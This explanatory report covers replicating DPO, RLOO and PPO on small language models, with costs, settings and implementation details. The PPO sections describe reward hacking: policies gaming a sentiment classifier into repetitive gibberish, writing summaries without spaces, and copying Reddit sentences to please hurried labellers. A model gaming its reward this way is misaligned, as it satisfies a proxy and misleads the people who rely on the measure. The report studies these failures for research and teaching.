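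A win rate doesn't show how far apart two models are, because it counts narrow and large wins equally. The average difference between their rewards on the same prompts does measure this. The filtering team reported averages of −27.5 for Qwen Base, −23.1 for SFT and −21.1 for DPO on one set of prompts, so DPO improved the average by about half as much as SFT had. A histogram of the differences would be better still, because it would also show any cluster of very bad answers.

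The ORPO team also found that the maximum answer length strongly affects leaderboard scores. The same DPO model scored 0.1575 with answers capped at 512 tokens, the length used in training, but 0.065 with a cap of 1,024. The best ORPO model fell from 0.19 to 0.0675. The cap therefore affected the score more than the choice between DPO and ORPO did. A low cap probably hides a model's failure to stop, because it cuts the answer off before the text deteriorates. Gao saw a similar trade-off, with truncated answers at 256 tokens and repetition at 1,024. A student should fix the cap before training and report how many answers reach it.

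Formatting also had a large effect. The team's first SFT model won only 54.1% against Qwen Base. The version that won 83.5% joined each prompt to its answer in one sequence and ended every turn with a stop marker. That 29-point gain is larger than any improvement from DPO in the table.

### When the loss hardly moves

Another team's best DPO model scored 0.0975, below the leaderboard's later pass mark of 0.1. The team tried betas from 0.01 to 0.2, learning rates from 1e-7 to 1e-6, and different amounts of data, but in most runs the loss stayed close to its starting value of 0.69. They looked for a bug and didn't find one.

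When beta is small, the loss can look flat even if the model has changed a great deal. Suppose training has opened a gap of 10 nats between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. At a beta of 0.1, this gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. At 0.01, which the team used in one of its plotted runs, the margin is only 0.1 and the loss is 0.64, which is easy to mistake for no progress on a noisy plot. The team noticed the model's answers becoming less coherent as it trained on more pairs, so the model was changing. Plotting the two log-ratios separately, without multiplying by beta, makes such changes visible.

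The team regarded DPO as a failure because it missed the pass mark, but the team's SFT model had scored 0.05. If both scores come from the same version of the leaderboard, DPO nearly doubled the SFT score, which is evidence that DPO improves on SFT, the claim a replication needs to support. By contrast, the small-sample team's win rate was far above the course's target, but there is almost no sign that DPO contributed to it.

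### RLOO with a learned reward model

Few of these teams completed the RLOO stage on UltraFeedback, and none showed a clear improvement over SFT. The ORPO team's RLOO model won 35.1% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from. The team blamed its settings and didn't investigate further.

The small-sample team added extra rewards to the learned one. Some came from prompting a Qwen 0.5B model to rate each answer's grammar, consistency or fluency from −5 to 0. Others came from simple rules that penalised long repeated passages or garbled endings. Win rates over Instruct ranged from 70.2% to 84.4%, and only a few of the 15 runs matched DPO's 83%. All five extra rewards did worse with 1,000 training examples than with 100. The results table has no entry for the learned reward alone, so it doesn't show whether the additions helped. Some entries, such as 78.5%, can't come from 100 prompts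 that each count as one win or loss, so it's unclear how much data they are based on.

The solo student used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a close relative of RLOO, with Nemotron as the reward instead of a separately learned reward model. The resulting model had a 61.1% win rate against Instruct, only slightly above DPO's 59.3%, even though GRPO trained directly on the test's judge.

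Results were mixed even when the reward was exact. In Countdown, the course's other task, the model combines given numbers to reach a target and a program checks the arithmetic. The filtering team's average score rose from 0.23 after SFT to 0.35 after RLOO, but the small-sample team's fell from 0.333 to 0.317, and the team with the flat DPO loss went from 0.18 to 0.12. If a student adds a learned reward model to a new RLOO implementation and the scores fall, either could be the cause. Getting RLOO to work with an exact reward first rules out the implementation.

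### How much DPO added

Passing the course's original test seems realistic for a student team. Two of the teams in the table reported win rates of about 59% and 83% for DPO against Instruct, though much of the improvement in both cases came from SFT. The evidence that DPO itself helps is weaker but consistent. Excluding the team whose judge helped label the data, DPO won 52% to 62% of direct comparisons with SFT. No team reported repeating its DPO run with several seeds, and most published only one or two runs after some tuning. DPO most likely gives a modest average gain that bad settings can wipe out.

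Feng and Yang found something similar in March 2026 with models around the size of GPT-2. DPO brought only small gains over a strong SFT baseline, and the gains depended on the task.

Even when the DPO model beats the SFT model directly, the gain may come from the extra training data rather than from DPO itself. Most teams did SFT on SmolTalk and DPO on UltraFeedback, so the DPO model had also seen tens of thousands of new good answers and might have improved just as much by imitating them. The ORPO team's other results make this a real possibility. ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, adds a penalty on the rejected answer to ordinary imitation of the chosen one, and needs no reference model. It beat the SFT model on 87.4% of prompts, but on only 69.3% without the imitation part.

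A good replication would therefore include a third model, made by continuing SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers. If the DPO model beats this one too, it has learned something from the rejected answers. The replication plan would include a prediction, written down in advance, that DPO will beat both SFT models on more than half the prompts with every seed.

This looks affordable, judging by the ORPO team's timings. On one L4 card with 24 gigabytes of memory, SFT on SmolTalk took 7 hours and 40 minutes, and a DPO pass over UltraFeedback took 2 hours and 44 minutes. At the speed of the SFT run, each control run, which imitates the chosen answers, should take a little over an hour. One SFT run, three DPO runs and three control runs would take about 19 hours, less than a tenth of the GPU time that Stanford expected one student's credit to buy. Scoring all seven models and Instruct on 1,000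 prompts would use 8,000 of the 100,000 free calls.

Much of the remaining work is preparing the data. Stanford warned students that most errors come from badly built datasets and recommended testing the data loader on a cheap machine first. The ORPO team's two SFT models support this advice.

### Ohio State's fixed tests

Ohio State University built the comparison between SFT and DPO into its spring 2026 project. Students start from Llama 3.2 1B and train it on a mixture of example answers that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models. They then run DPO from their best SFT checkpoint, on preference pairs prepared for the institute's own 1-billion-parameter model. Both stages use low-rank adapters. Every team must run the SFT model and the DPO model on the same four tests:

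- IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words
- the Tülu 3 safety set, with harmful and sensitive requests and others likely to trigger a refusal
- GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems from Li's comparison
- MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

Each model gets its own score rather than being judged against an opponent, and the effect of DPO is the difference between two scores. A team can't get a better result by choosing a weaker opponent, as happens when one team compares its model with Qwen Base and another with Qwen Instruct. Scores from different teams are also easier to compare, as long as everyone uses the same prompt format and scoring rule.

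Separate tests also reveal declines in specific skills that an overall win rate can hide. The team with the flat DPO loss found one when reading its models' answers. The SFT model correctly calculated a bookstore's profit, but the DPO model got the same problem wrong. Friendlier answers to other prompts could hide a decline in arithmetic in a win rate over hundreds of mixed prompts, but the decline would lower the model's GSM8K score.

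Refusals are another example. A model that refuses every request would handle all the harmful ones correctly but be useless, and a single win rate mixes these two effects in proportions that depend on the test prompts. Ohio State University asks students to analyse how refusals change after DPO and whether the model becomes less factual or less varied. One suggested extension is to vary the strength of preference training and plot the refusal rate against task performance, as a safety counterpart to the plot of reward against KL divergence for film reviews.

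None of the four fixed tests measures whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read. A 1-billion-parameter model may also solve so few of the maths and coding problems that its scores have little room to fall. Strict answer formats can distort the comparison too, as they did in Li's study, so a large gain in score after DPO might only mean that the model had learned the format. Students should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before interpreting a change.

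Ohio State University forbids students from choosing settings based on test results, so a team that wants to compare several values of beta needs a separate set of validation prompts. Teams must submit their seeds, configuration files and commands, and the instructors rerun some of the experiments.

A team doing the Stanford task could usefully combine the two courses' methods by running its SFT and DPO models on IFEval and GSM8K as well as comparing them with Nemotron. If the win rate rises while both test scores stay level, DPO has probably improved the style of the answers. If the GSM8K score falls, DPO has made the model worse at math, which the team would not have seen from the win rate alone.

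## PPO on GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as the reward

The Stanford teams could check their reinforcement learning code against Countdown's exact reward. A ready-made sentiment classifier serves the same purpose for GPT-2. GPT-2 writes a short text, the classifier scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring texts more likely. If the score doesn't rise, the problem is in the PPO code or its settings.

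In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human judgements, after first trying the method with a classifier in place of the humans. The University of Toronto set a similar task as a course project in autumn 2025.

### One PPO step

In each PPO step, the policy generates a completion for each prompt in a batch, and the code stores the probability the policy assigned to each sampled token. The classifier then gives each finished text a single score.

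Then comes the KL penalty. The frozen reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and each token receives the reward

rₜ = −β × [ log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ) ]

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. The last token also receives the classifier's score. Added up over the answer, these rewards are the score minus β times the answer's log-ratio, and the average of that is the objective from the first section.

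Suppose the last token has a probability of 0.30 under the policy and 0.20 under the reference model. Its log-ratio is 0.41 nats, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.02. If the classifier's score is 1.50, the token's reward is 1.48.

That number alone doesn't show whether the token was a good choice, because the earlier text may already have made a high score likely. PPO therefore trains a value model to predict the remaining reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is the actual reward minus the value model's prediction just before that token. If the prediction before the last token was 1.10, that token's advantage is 1.48 − 1.10 = 0.38.

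Earlier tokens need one more formula, known as generalized advantage estimation. Write Vₜ for the prediction just before token t. The surprise at that token, and its advantage, are

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + λ Aₜ₊₁

With λ = 0.95, a common setting, a second-to-last token with a surprise of −0.10 gets an advantage of −0.10 + 0.95 × 0.38 = 0.26. Credit for a good ending passes back to earlier tokens, shrinking by 5% per token. In a 24-token text, the first token receives about 31% of the last token's surprise.

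The update itself uses the ratio ρₜ between the token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the text:

objective = min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. For the token above, raising its probability from 0.30 to 0.33 makes the ratio 1.1 and the objective 0.42. At a probability of 0.39 the ratio is 1.3, but the clipped term holds the objective at 1.2 × 0.38 = 0.46. The objective is flat above 0.36, so the token contributes no gradient once its probability passes that point. If the advantage were −0.38, the gradient would be zero once the probability fell below 0.24. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. A token with a negative advantage whose ratio has risen to 1.3 keeps its full gradient, which lowers its probability again.

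At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. PPO uses each batch several times, typically four, and the policy changes between passes, so the ratios can move far enough from 1 to be clipped. The value model also learns to predict the rewards in the batch.

The ratio and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, and students often mix them up. The ratio compares the policy with itself a few updates ago, while the penalty compares it with the reference model. Even if every update is small, the policy can end up very far from the reference model after many of them.

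### Four models in memory, or three

Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* lists four models in PPO: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model and the value model, which is also a large language model. The policy and value model are trained and need about 16 bytes per parameter. The reward and reference models are frozen and need 4 bytes per parameter in 32-bit precision or 2 bytes in a 16-bit format. The table assumes 4 bytes, a DistilBERT classifier with 66 million parameters as the reward model for GPT-2 small, and a full-size reward model for the larger policy.

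| Model | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Policy with 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2.0 GB | 16 GB |
| Value model | 2.0 GB | 16 GB |
| Reference model | 0.5 GB | 4 GB |
| Reward model | 0.3 GB | 4 GB |
| Total for PPO | 4.7 GB | 40 GB |
| Total without a value model | 2.7 GB | 24 GB |

GPT-2 small fits on almost any GPU a student can rent or borrow, but a billion-parameter policy doesn't fit on a 24-gigabyte card, at least when all its weights are trained. PPO needs four models in memory at most, because some programs save most of the value model's memory by giving the policy a second output that predicts the value.

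GPT-2 computes a score for each of 50,257 possible tokens at every position, so 1,024 answers of 24 tokens produce almost 5 gigabytes of output, which takes more memory than all four models together. Good code runs the batch through the models in small portions. A student whose GPT-2 run crashes for lack of memory should check how much output it processes at once before looking at the size of the models.

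RLOO does away with the value model, because the other answers to the same prompt take over its job:

advantage of answer i = rᵢ − average reward of the other k − 1 answers

Suppose the policy writes four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The first answer's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three, or 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The second answer's advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The third and fourth answers have advantages of −2/3 and 2/3. The update changes the log-probability of each whole answer in proportion to its advantage, raising it if the advantage is positive and lowering it if negative. Leaving an answer out of its own comparison keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the number subtracted from its reward doesn't depend on that answer. The KL penalty is subtracted from each answer's reward before the comparison.

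RLOO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a dull opening that added nothing to the first answer still gets 2/3. That seems a small loss when the answer is only a sentence or two about a film. RLOO also needs several answers per prompt, so at four each, 1,024 answers cover only 256 prompts. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when a program marks answers right or wrong, but hardly ever with a classifier that returns a decimal.

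### The original experiment

Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2 large for their work with human labels but the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for the classifier experiment, and their released code works only with the smaller model. They first fine-tuned the model on a collection of novels. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy generated the next 24. The reward was the log-odds from a small classifier trained on Amazon product reviews, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the classifier's probability that the text is positive.

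Training used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, with four passes over each batch, for about 7,800 updates. In five runs with different seeds, the policy trained directly on the classifier's score. In other runs, the team used the classifier to simulate a person who could only pick the best of several continuations, and trained a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy did nearly as well as with direct access to the score. Training a reward model this way is a good extension for a student with a working PPO program, and the overoptimization experiments use the same setup of a known reward and a learned copy.

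Runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments the team set a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training. After each batch, the code calculated the relative error between the measured KL divergence and the target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. β can therefore change by at most 2% per batch and needs at least about 35 batches to double. The target for the five-seed runs was 8 nats.

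The most useful part for a replication is a ceiling. With a known reward, one can approximate the best possible policy from the film-review section by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). The weighted average of the rewards is then the best reachable reward R, and the KL divergence at which it occurs is

KL = R/β − log( average weight )

For the toy prompt with two equally likely answers and β = 2, this gives a reward of 0.62 and a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, which are useful values for testing the code. The same set of samples works for every β. The method fails at high KL divergence because the texts that matter become too rare to appear in the samples. Very roughly, it needs exp(KL) samples per prompt, about 3,000 at 8 nats and over 160,000 at 12.

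After two million continuations, the PPO runs were still well below this ceiling, and longer training closed most of the gap. This matters when interpreting the plot in the DPO paper, where PPO did worse than DPO even with the true reward. A PPO curve below the ceiling may only mean that training stopped too early, and a student who plots the ceiling can see how much room for improvement was left.

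### What happens when the penalty is too small

*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) used a DistilBERT classifier trained on film reviews as the reward, and PPO raised GPT-2's average sentiment score on held-out prompts from 0.27 to 0.80. A student with working code can expect a rise of roughly that size, though it depends on the setup. As in the DPO experiment, the figure means little without the KL divergence.

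Ziegler and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty and published sample continuations. These were strings of loosely positive words, including "easily easily easily", and two samples for the same prompt began identically. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens, but still got gibberish.

The formula for the best policy explains the collapse. As β approaches zero, exp(r/β) increasingly favours the highest-scoring text, so a perfect optimiser would produce that text every time. That text need not be sensible, because the classifier learned from real reviews and its scores for incoherent text are close to arbitrary.

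The right β depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is the classifier's probability, it can't exceed 1. At β = 0.5, the best policy then favours a perfect continuation over a worthless one by a factor of at most 7.4 relative to the reference model, so training will seem to do very little. At β = 0.05, the limit is nearly 500 million. Log-odds have no upper limit. Moving a text from 0.27 to 0.80 adds 0.53 to the reward in probability but 2.4 in log-odds, so the same β gives a KL penalty several times weaker relative to the reward. The difference is especially large near 1, where going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 0.01 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds. A policy trained on log-odds therefore has a strong incentive to make positive text even more positive. Anyone copying a β from a tutorial should check which of the two rewards it used.

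From this, a student can predict three results before training. Average sentiment will rise during training. The KL divergence will rise with it, and will rise further for smaller β. At β = 0, the continuations will become repetitive and stop making sense. I would be surprised if a correct program failed to show any one of these results, so the experiment is useful for checking the program but provides little evidence on disputed questions.

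### The Toronto version

Bereyhi asks teams to tune DistilGPT2 or GPT-2 small with PPO and compare the result with supervised fine-tuning. The stated aim is to demonstrate how PPO can shape a model's outputs under a reward, and teams are not expected to produce a high-performing model. They must also change the reward, for example by adding word-level rules, combining several signals, or training a reward model on other sentiment data. In at most five pages, they report the average reward, examples from before and after training, measures of diversity and fluency, and ablations (runs with one component removed or altered).

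A team should also measure KL divergence, which isn't among the required measurements. Diversity and fluency partly overlap with it, but fluency scores can mislead. A common fluency score is the probability that the original GPT-2 assigns to the new text, and language models tend to assign very high probability to repetition. A policy that repeats one phrase could therefore score well on fluency while its diversity collapses.

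The brief doesn't specify what text the supervised baseline should be trained on. Sampling continuations from GPT-2 and fine-tuning on the quarter that the classifier scores highest would give a closer comparison with PPO, because both methods would then learn only from the model's own text and the classifier. Positive film reviews are the more obvious choice, but they would give the baseline human writing that PPO doesn't use.

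The brief's "few thousand update steps" will use much less data than the original 7,800 because the batches will be much smaller. With 128 texts per batch and four updates on each batch, 2,000 updates use 64,000 continuations, about 3% of what Ziegler and colleagues used. Each run should take an hour or two at most on a modest GPU, so testing four values of β with three seeds each is feasible. The reward will probably still be well below the ceiling when a run ends.

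### The TRL library and its old tutorials

Most students will use TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face. Its first version largely followed the structure of Ziegler and colleagues' method, including a β that adjusted automatically by default. The library has changed a great deal since then. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) used version 1.14 in September 2026.

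Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) divided the library into a stable part, where updates shouldn't break existing code, and an experimental part, where Hugging Face may change or remove code in any release without notice. The trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models, RLOO and GRPO are stable, but the list of trainers in the *TRL* documentation marks PPO as experimental.

Changes to TRL's PPO trainer affect older tutorials most. Up to version 0.11, the trainer accepted any reward signal, including a handcrafted rule, and the documentation linked to a notebook that trained GPT-2 on sentiment, the same task as in this section. Version 0.12 removed that trainer and gave its name, PPOTrainer, to a different one, according to the release notes *Major and breaking changes*. The current class has since moved to trl.experimental.ppo. Correcting the import line in an old notebook doesn't fix it, because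 the current class expects different arguments.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation shows the new arrangement. The trainer takes a reward model and a value model as arguments, where the old one took scores that the student's own code had computed. It passes the policy's tokens straight to the reward model, so a DistilBERT classifier, which splits text into different tokens, won't work without changes. Students have three ways around this:

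- Install version 0.11.4, the last before the removal, in a separate environment with other packages from the same period, and run the old notebook. This is quick, but the code is a dead end.
- Fine-tune a GPT-2 model with a single output as the sentiment classifier. It shares the policy's tokens, so the current PPO trainer can use it.
- Switch to the stable RLOO trainer, which accepts an ordinary Python function as the reward. The function can call any classifier.

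RLOO is the safest choice for a replication that has to run again next year. If a course requires students to write PPO from scratch, GPT-2 small is forgiving enough for that.

The current PPO trainer's default settings don't match the original experiment. Its learning rate is 0.000003, about a fifth of what Ziegler and colleagues used for this task. β stays fixed at 0.05, so a student who wants runs at a KL of 8 nats has to write a rule that adjusts β or find the right value by trial and error. The trainer also has no setting for an entropy bonus, which Toronto suggests removing as an ablation.

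The training log contains two KL figures: objective/kl, which measures the distance from the reference model and belongs in the plot, and policy/approxkl_avg, which measures only the latest update. Hugging Face recommends watching val/ratio, the average probability ratio, which should stay near 1; a value of 2 or 0.1 means that the updates are too large. It also recommends checking that the reward after the KL penalty keeps rising. That reward will also rise when β is too small and the text has turned to gibberish, so reading the sample texts in the log is as important as watching the curves.

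### What people wanted instead

The classifier experiment uses no human preferences. To measure the difference this makes, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 5,000 choices by paid labellers, who picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. Other labellers then compared this model with one trained on the review classifier, and preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of 1,024 excerpts.

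The human choices were far less consistent than the classifier's. Two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Training on five thousand of these noisy choices still worked better than training on the classifier's consistent scores, which measured something slightly different from the intended target. Part of the gap surely comes from the classifier's training data, since happy passages in fiction don't read like positive product reviews. A classifier trained on fiction might have done better. The comparison also rests on one training run per model, and the team left out error bars because it couldn't estimate how much results vary between runs.

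Human labels caused a problem of their own when the same team moved on to summaries. A model trained on 60,000 human choices learned to copy whole sentences from Reddit posts, and 71% of the sentences it wrote were copied. Labellers preferred its summaries to the posters' own 96% of the time. The team's explanation was that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that labellers in a hurry could check for it quickly. PPO had raised the reward as intended. Training GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier also shows a student that PPO can raise a reward, but it doesn't test whether human labellers are rewarding the right thing.

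## PPO with human preferences on Reddit summaries

OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), this time collecting labels more carefully. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept comparing the labellers' choices with their own. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. This disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can look on this data. An open reproduction from 2024 has made parts of the study feasible for a student.

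### The original study

The model reads a Reddit post and writes a summary of fewer than 48 tokens. OpenAI used the posters' own summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), as the example answers for SFT and compared the model's summaries against them in its tests. More than half the posts came from a forum about relationships.

In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to those the Reddit posters wrote. The rate for an SFT model ten times larger was 43%. PPO also made the summaries longer, which explains part of the gain. Adjusting for length lowered the PPO models' preference rates by about 5 percentage points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model's rate was still about 65%.

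The reinforcement learning run for that larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The team also tried at least seven learning rates for SFT and for the reward model, trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds, and kept the most accurate one. That much tuning is beyond a student budget, and it is unclear how much the result depended on it.

### A reproduction with open models

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole pipeline with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 for every stage and model size, and ran each size with four seeds. Each SFT run made one pass over 116,722 posts with summaries, and each reward model one pass over 92,858 preference pairs. Each PPO run, with β fixed at 0.05, then generated a million summaries in batches of 512. Four updates per batch gave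 about 7,800 updates, the same number as in the GPT-2 sentiment experiment. They used machines with eight H100 cards.

Published counts of the preference pairs differ. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons, the training file used in 2024 has 92,858, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) lists 73,396 for training. Students should therefore state which version of the data they used.

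The reward models improved with size:

| Reward model | Accuracy on human validation pairs | Standard deviation over four seeds | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 0.2 points | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 0.3 points | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 0.4 points | 76.7% |

Pairs of labellers agreed 72% of the time on the original training data, so 69% is close to what one person would score. The Pythia figures work out at about 2.2 points of accuracy per doubling of reward model size, similar to the gain of about 1.8 points that OpenAI found in the original study.

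The 40% in the last column is strange, because a reward model that picks the human choice 63% of the time should usually agree with another reasonable judge more often than chance. Either the small reward models learned to favor something that GPT-3.5 consistently rates lower, or the measurement was faulty. The models are public, so a student could check this with a newer judge in an afternoon.

GPT-3.5 also replaced the human labellers in the final test. It preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the posters' own nearly 80% of the time, and win rates generally rose with model size. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. These results are good evidence that the size trend holds, but they don't show that the new models are better than OpenAI's larger one, because people, not GPT-3.5, judged that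 model's 65% win rate. PPO again made the summaries longer, but it also beat SFT when the summaries were of similar length.

### Two runs with high rewards and bad summaries

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They scored better than the others on the training objective, reward minus the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to those written by the posters less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to write without spaces, in strings like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

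At β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points from the reward. The 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores for the validation summaries had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the policy had to raise its score by two and a half standard deviations to offset the penalty, and it raised it by more. The training data presumably held few summaries without spaces, so the reward model had not learned to score them lower. This is overoptimization, which later sections measure as a curve.

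The runs at each size differed only in their seeds. The accuracy of the reward models did not predict the collapse, since the four at this size were within a fraction of a point of each other. Picking the most accurate one, as OpenAI did, therefore probably would not have prevented it. The learning rate is not an obvious cause either, because OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy started with one five times higher. Huang and colleagues described the problem only at the smallest size. This is consistent with weaker reward models being easier to exploit, but four seeds are too few to be sure.

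Even a correct program may fail when training at this size. Hugging Face got a good result from a single run to test its PPO trainer, starting from the SFT and reward models that Huang and colleagues had released. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model. A student can't tell from one run whether such a result is typical. Saving checkpoints throughout the run helps, because a policy that ends in gibberish may have written good summaries halfway through.

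### The implementation details that matter most

Huang and colleagues list 25 details, many of which they recovered from OpenAI's code. Of the details below, they tested only reward whitening in a controlled comparison. The case for the others rests mainly on reasoning about the algorithm, but that reasoning is easy to check.

**The padding token should differ from the end-of-text token.** Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the code fills the short ones with a padding token and excludes that token from the loss. Many scripts reuse the end-of-text token as padding, which excludes the real end token too. The model then doesn't learn to stop during SFT and often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Adding a new token for padding solves the problem.

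**Disabling dropout** removes a source of noise from PPO. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets slightly different probabilities each time. If a token has a probability of 0.30 when the policy writes it and 0.27 when the code recomputes it, the PPO ratio is 0.9 before the policy has been updated. The same noise affects the KL penalty. Without dropout, the ratios are 1 until the first update on a batch, as they should be.

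**The reward is read at the end token.** A reward model computes a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the one at the end token, so the others are meaningless. In one example from a 1-billion-parameter model, most tokens got numbers between −7 and −2, the question mark just before the end token got 0.24, and the end token got 0.65. Code that reads one position too early still returns a plausible number, so the mistake is hard to spot, and it's worth printing these numbers for a few summaries before starting PPO.

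**Summaries without an end token get a fixed score.** The policy always generates 53 tokens, and the code cuts the text off at the first end token. If there isn't one, the reward model's score isn't valid. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI set the score to −1 in these cases, and they recommend doing the same. Without such a rule, PPO would train on meaningless scores and do less to keep summaries short. The −1 makes sense only because the code has already shifted the rewards so that the posters' own summaries average zero.

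Hugging Face's trainer has an option that subtracts a penalty from an unfinished text's score instead of replacing the score, so a 4.5 becomes 3.5 under a penalty of 1. Replacement can also raise the score of a bad summary. Huang and colleagues print an SFT summary that their largest reward model scored at −3.4, and leaving out its end token would have raised that to −1. Whichever rule a student uses, the log should show the share of summaries that end properly.

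OpenAI initialized the value model from the reward model, which already encodes much of the information the value model needs. A value model with a randomly initialized output layer would make poor predictions at first, and the policy would drift in response to the errors. OpenAI also kept the value model's weights separate from the policy's, because early value updates to shared weights could damage what the policy had learned before PPO. Students who share the weights to save memory take on that risk.

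**Whitening.** To whiten a set of numbers, the code subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. PPO does this to the advantages in each batch, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale. Whitening the rewards as well is optional, and the code then adds the mean back:

whitened reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation + mean

In the controlled comparison, reward whitening made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but it made little difference among summaries of similar length. The whitening formula may explain the shortening. Suppose a 30-token summary gets a score of 3 at the end and, ignoring the KL penalty, zero reward everywhere else. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so whitening turns the 3 into about 5.5 and each zero into about −0.09. The total for this summary is still 3, but the code applies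 the same shift to a whole batch, so each extra token adds a small negative reward. A student who wants to match the published win rates should leave reward whitening off.

### DPO as a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also rank answers by their implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate as their reward models. The implicit reward ranked the validation pairs less accurately than the reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. The implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both tended to fall during training.

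A learning rate that suits a reward model may not suit DPO, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, put much more effort into tuning DPO on the same summaries with the Pythia models and still found a gap over three seeds. They also trained an intermediate model, which scored a summary by summing its tokens' log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's. It ranked pairs less accurately than the ordinary reward model but more accurately than DPO. So part of DPO's drop in accuracy comes from spreading the reward over all the tokens, and part from subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities.

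Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries per post from a policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those new pairs. This beat DPO on the human pairs, even though the reward model was trained on the same human pairs. They argue this is because recognising a good summary is easier to learn than writing one.

### What a student can redo, and what it costs

Huang and colleagues don't give run times, so these estimates are based on operation counts. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about two. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, training a 1-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over the preference pairs takes about half an hour. At that speed, a PPO run takes about 23 hours, because it generates and scores a million summaries and trains both the policy and the value model on each of them four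 times.

Real code is less efficient, and published times give an idea of how much:

- *Tulu 3* (2024) reports 65 hours on eight GPUs for reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter model. Scaled down by size alone, that is 65 GPU-hours for a model with 1 billion.
- PPO runs in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) took 12 to 18 hours on two workstation cards, or 24 to 36 GPU-hours.
- *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists PPO runs of about two A100-hours, presumably with far fewer than a million episodes.

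| Part of the study | Estimated H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One 1-billion-parameter reward model | 0.5 to 2 | $2 to $6 |
| One 1-billion-parameter DPO model | 0.7 to 2 | $2 to $6 |
| Summaries from the released SFT and PPO models | a few | about $10 |
| One 1-billion-parameter PPO run | 23 to 65 | $70 to $195 |
| All 12 PPO runs | 1,000 to 2,800 | $3,000 to $8,400 |

Training the reward model is the best place to start. The published accuracy of 62.8% has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between seeds, which makes it an unusually precise target. But a student has to test on the whole validation set, because the data came in batches made with different policies, and the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch to 77% on another. Accuracy on only the first thousand rows could miss the target by many points even if the code has no bugs.

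A class could also run a smaller version of the original study's scaling experiment. OpenAI trained reward models from 160 million parameters upwards on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and found that doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy and doubling the model size about 1.8. A team could train Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on all, half and a quarter of the pairs, with three seeds for each combination. By the same arithmetic, those 27 runs need about four H100-hours, or perhaps a dozen with inefficient code. The team could record OpenAI's two figures as its predictions before it begins.

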